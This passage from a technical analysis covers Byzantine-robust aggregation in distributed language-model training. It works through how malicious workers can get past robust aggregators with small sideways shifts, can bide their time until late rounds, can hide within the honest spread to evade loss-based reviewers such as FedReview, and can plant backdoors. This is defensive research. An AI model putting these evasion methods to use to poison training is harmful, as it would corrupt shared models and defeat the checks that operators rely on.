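The aggregator doesn't clip this message. Its output then becomes the next round's v, so the attack also moves the point the defence relies on. Momentum even helps the attacker, because v changes slowly and the direction at right angles to it stays almost the same from round to round.

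Özfatura and colleagues tested whether a steady direction matters by running the "A Little Is Enough" attack against the trimmed mean. When they reversed the sign of the shift every round, the model trained normally. With β = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, they also measured a cosine of 0.77 between v and the malicious messages but only 0.2 between v and the honest average, so a check of angles would have been more likely to flag the honest workers than the malicious ones. The new attack reduced accuracy by up to 33% in their image-classification tests.

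A rough estimate suggests that the attack would also work on pseudo-gradients. Suppose eight honest workers send updates of length L with a pairwise cosine of 0.10, so their average has length 0.46L. If v is as long as this average but points in an unrelated direction, each honest update is about 1.1L from v, and τ must be at least that large to leave the honest updates unclipped. Two malicious workers can then push the model sideways by 0.22L per round, almost half the length of the honest average. A smaller τ wouldn't help, because it shortens the honest and malicious contributions by the same factor.

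Özfatura and colleagues make v harder to predict. Their aggregator splits the workers into groups and clips each group's updates around a point that depends on the earlier groups. A pool of ten workers has few groups, so an attacker might still guess v well enough. The attacker can also avoid being clipped by keeping its shift small and letting it add up over many rounds.

### What momentum adds when rounds are long and few

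Averaging within each update already reduces noise, and momentum with β = 0.9 cuts the remaining variance to 1/19. This could help DiLoCo a lot. If eight honest updates have a pairwise cosine of 0.10 and all their disagreement is noise that is independent from round to round, momentum raises the cosine to 0.68 and lowers the spread-to-mean ratio s from 1.9 to 0.63. The min-max attack could then no longer reverse the honest average.

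This assumes that the shared part of the updates stays the same from round to round, which is doubtful. Some of the measured agreement probably comes from workers correcting noise that the previous round left in the shared model. That noise is different each time, so momentum would average out this agreement too. Settling the question would require measuring the cosines between updates from different rounds.

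Momentum also makes messages out of date. With β = 0.9, the average contribution to a message is nine rounds old. That is nine steps at H = 1 but 4,500 steps at H = 500, or 7% of a 64,000-step run.

Having few rounds also weakens the convergence guarantees. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) combines worker momentum with outer steps of fixed length. Several terms in its bound, including those for noise and for the distance from the starting point to the solution, fall only as 1/K^(1/4) over K rounds. This factor is 0.06 for 64,000 rounds and 0.30 for 128. More data per message can make up for this in the noise terms, but not in the starting-point term. Another term, 4κζ, doesn't shrink as K grows (κ here uses plain rather than squared distances). The theorem covers one gradient per round, so it doesn't directly apply to pseudo-gradients.

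Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, apply momentum twice. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and then a running average of that average. When each new value has a small weight, this leaves about half the noise variance of ordinary momentum. With a weight of 0.1, the variance falls to 1/38 of its original value instead of 1/19, but the average contribution is 18 rounds old instead of nine. Ordinary momentum with a weight of 1/19 has the same delay and reduces the variance to 1/37, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the longer memory. At H = 500, 18 rounds are 14% of the run.

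Li and colleagues' compression method may be more useful to DiLoCo. Each worker sends only the largest changes to its running average, and the aggregator adds them to a stored copy of that average. The robust rule then works on full vectors, so a coordinate-wise median isn't taken over mostly zeros, as it would be with ordinary sparse messages. But the aggregator has to store one model-sized vector per worker. Even with both kinds of averaging, the final error contains κζ².

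Variance reduction corrects for the delay. A worker computes the gradient of each new batch at both the current model and the previous one, and uses the difference to bring its old average up to date. Karimireddy and colleagues show that this improves the bound on the squared gradient from order 1/√T to order 1/T^(2/3), but it requires two gradients per batch. With local steps, a worker would have to repeat all H steps on the same batches, starting from the previous shared model. The correction only helps if the two runs stay similar, and they may not after 500 steps of AdamW.

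None of these methods averages out differences in data between workers, so a malicious worker can adapt to all of them by making its shift look like such a difference. It also doesn't have to compute a running average. It can behave honestly for most of the run and attack in the last few rounds, which at H = 500 still cover thousands of steps.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each message with the average of the n − b messages closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages. This helps when honest workers are evenly split between −1 and +1. Without mixing, a single malicious +1 makes Krum and both medians return +1 instead of the honest mean, 0. With 50 honest workers on each side, mixing averages each message with all the others except one from the opposite side. The average is 0.02 for each worker that sent +1 and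 0 for each that sent −1, so the error is at most 0.02.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing shrinks the squared honest spread by a factor of order b/n and moves the honest average only slightly. Any rule with a bounded κ therefore has a κ of order b/n after mixing, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

Mixing can still prevent a reversal in a small pool, where b/n is not small. Suppose eight honest workers send updates with a pairwise cosine of 0.10, and two malicious ones each send −1.18 times the honest average, just inside the min-max limit. Krum alone outputs the malicious update. With mixing, the eight messages closest to an honest one are itself, both malicious copies and five other honest updates, so a quarter of every mixed message is malicious. Krum then keeps 0.75 − 0.25 · 1.18 = 46% of the honest average. Mixing therefore limits the damage here but doesn't remove the malicious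 updates, and plain averaging would keep more of the honest average, 56%.

Bucketing, an older method, divides the messages into random groups, or buckets, and passes each bucket's average to the robust rule. Buckets of two halve the noise variance, but each malicious worker can corrupt its whole bucket's average. The table shows the squared error that the coordinate-wise median's guarantee allows, in units of the original squared spread, if every malicious worker lands in a different bucket.

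| Pool | Without bucketing | With buckets of two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 workers, 10 malicious | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 workers, 2 malicious | 7.1 | 18 |

Bucketing improves the guarantee for the large pool but makes it much worse for the small one, where two of only five buckets may be malicious. *Fixing by Mixing* argues more generally that random buckets reduce the variance on average but weaken protection in the worst case.

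Neither method can remove the error that heterogeneity causes. Suppose eight workers train on English text and two on code. If all ten are honest, the model should learn both. If the two are malicious and only pretend to train on code, the honest workers' loss covers only English. The messages can be identical in both cases throughout the run, so even an aggregator with a complete record of them can't tell whether the model should learn code. The heterogeneity part of the lower bound, (b/n)·ζ², therefore applies to any algorithm.

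An attacker would do better against mixing by pushing the average sideways than by trying to reverse it. In the pool of ten, a quarter of a one-spread shift gets through in every round, and that quarter is about half as long as the honest average.

### Testing updates on data

An aggregator can also apply each update to the shared model and measure the loss on test data. FedReview, the defence proposed by Zheng and colleagues, lets other workers do this:

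1. The server sends all of a round's updates to randomly chosen reviewers, who did not take part in that round.
2. Each reviewer applies the updates to the model one at a time, measures the loss on its own training data and ranks them.
3. The reviewer counts an update as suspicious if its loss is above the median by more than the typical distance from the median.
4. The server takes the median of the reviewers' counts, removes that many updates by majority vote on the rankings, and averages the rest.

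The default limit in step 3 is strict. Half of the losses lie within the typical distance of the median, so if the losses are spread symmetrically, about a quarter exceed the limit even when everyone is honest.

Zheng and colleagues report up to 30% higher accuracy than with MultiKrum, the trimmed mean or the median, but they mainly tested strongly reversed averages, which raise the loss directly and are the easiest for this kind of check to catch. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a related rule, Zeno, which scores gradients by their effect on the loss of a small sample. Zeno reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when malicious workers trained on wrong labels, but only 33.4% under the hidden shift and 22.4% when they reversed their gradients. Allen-Zhu and colleagues suspect that the samples were too small to show whether a gradient pointed the wrong way.

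FedReview would need changes for DiLoCo, where all workers take part in every round and none are free to review. The workers could review each other's updates, but each would have to receive ten models per round instead of one, which is 20 gigabytes instead of 2 for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters. The aggregator could avoid this by testing the updates itself. In federated learning the aggregator often has no suitable data, but a pool that trains on public web text can hold some of it back for testing.

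Long rounds make it practical to test each update's loss. Measuring the loss on a batch takes about a third as much computation as a training step, so testing ten updates on 15 batches each takes as much as about 50 steps. That is 10% of one worker's computation in a 500-step round. At H = 1, testing ten updates on even a single batch would take more than three times as much computation as the training step.

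Each round's harm is also easier to detect when there are fewer rounds. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the final loss by 0.1, spread equally across rounds. With 128 rounds, each round adds about 0.0008. If the loss difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tokens (a token is a word or part of one), testing on about 66,000 independent tokens makes this increase twice its standard error. With 64,000 rounds, the same test would need about 33 million tokens per update, even if the standard deviation were √500 times smaller.

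But a constant sideways push does more harm each time it is repeated. Near a minimum, the added loss grows with the square of the total shift, so the first of 128 equal pushes causes only 1/16,384 of the final harm. The model may already have moved a long way by the time a test detects the damage.

Testing each update on its own can favour the attacker, because honest updates contain noise that raises the loss. If the loss curves equally in all directions, shifting the honest average sideways by 0.3 spreads raises the loss only 9% as much as the noise in a typical honest update does. A malicious update with that shift would therefore rank above most honest ones. The aggregator could instead test the average of all updates with and without one worker's update. This measures what the worker contributes, but the difference is smaller, so detecting it takes more test data.

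An informed attacker can run the same tests on its own text and reduce its shift until the update passes. Under FedReview, a malicious reviewer also receives the honest updates, so it can measure their spread and later hide an attack within it. A backdoor passes even more easily, since it barely changes the loss on ordinary text.
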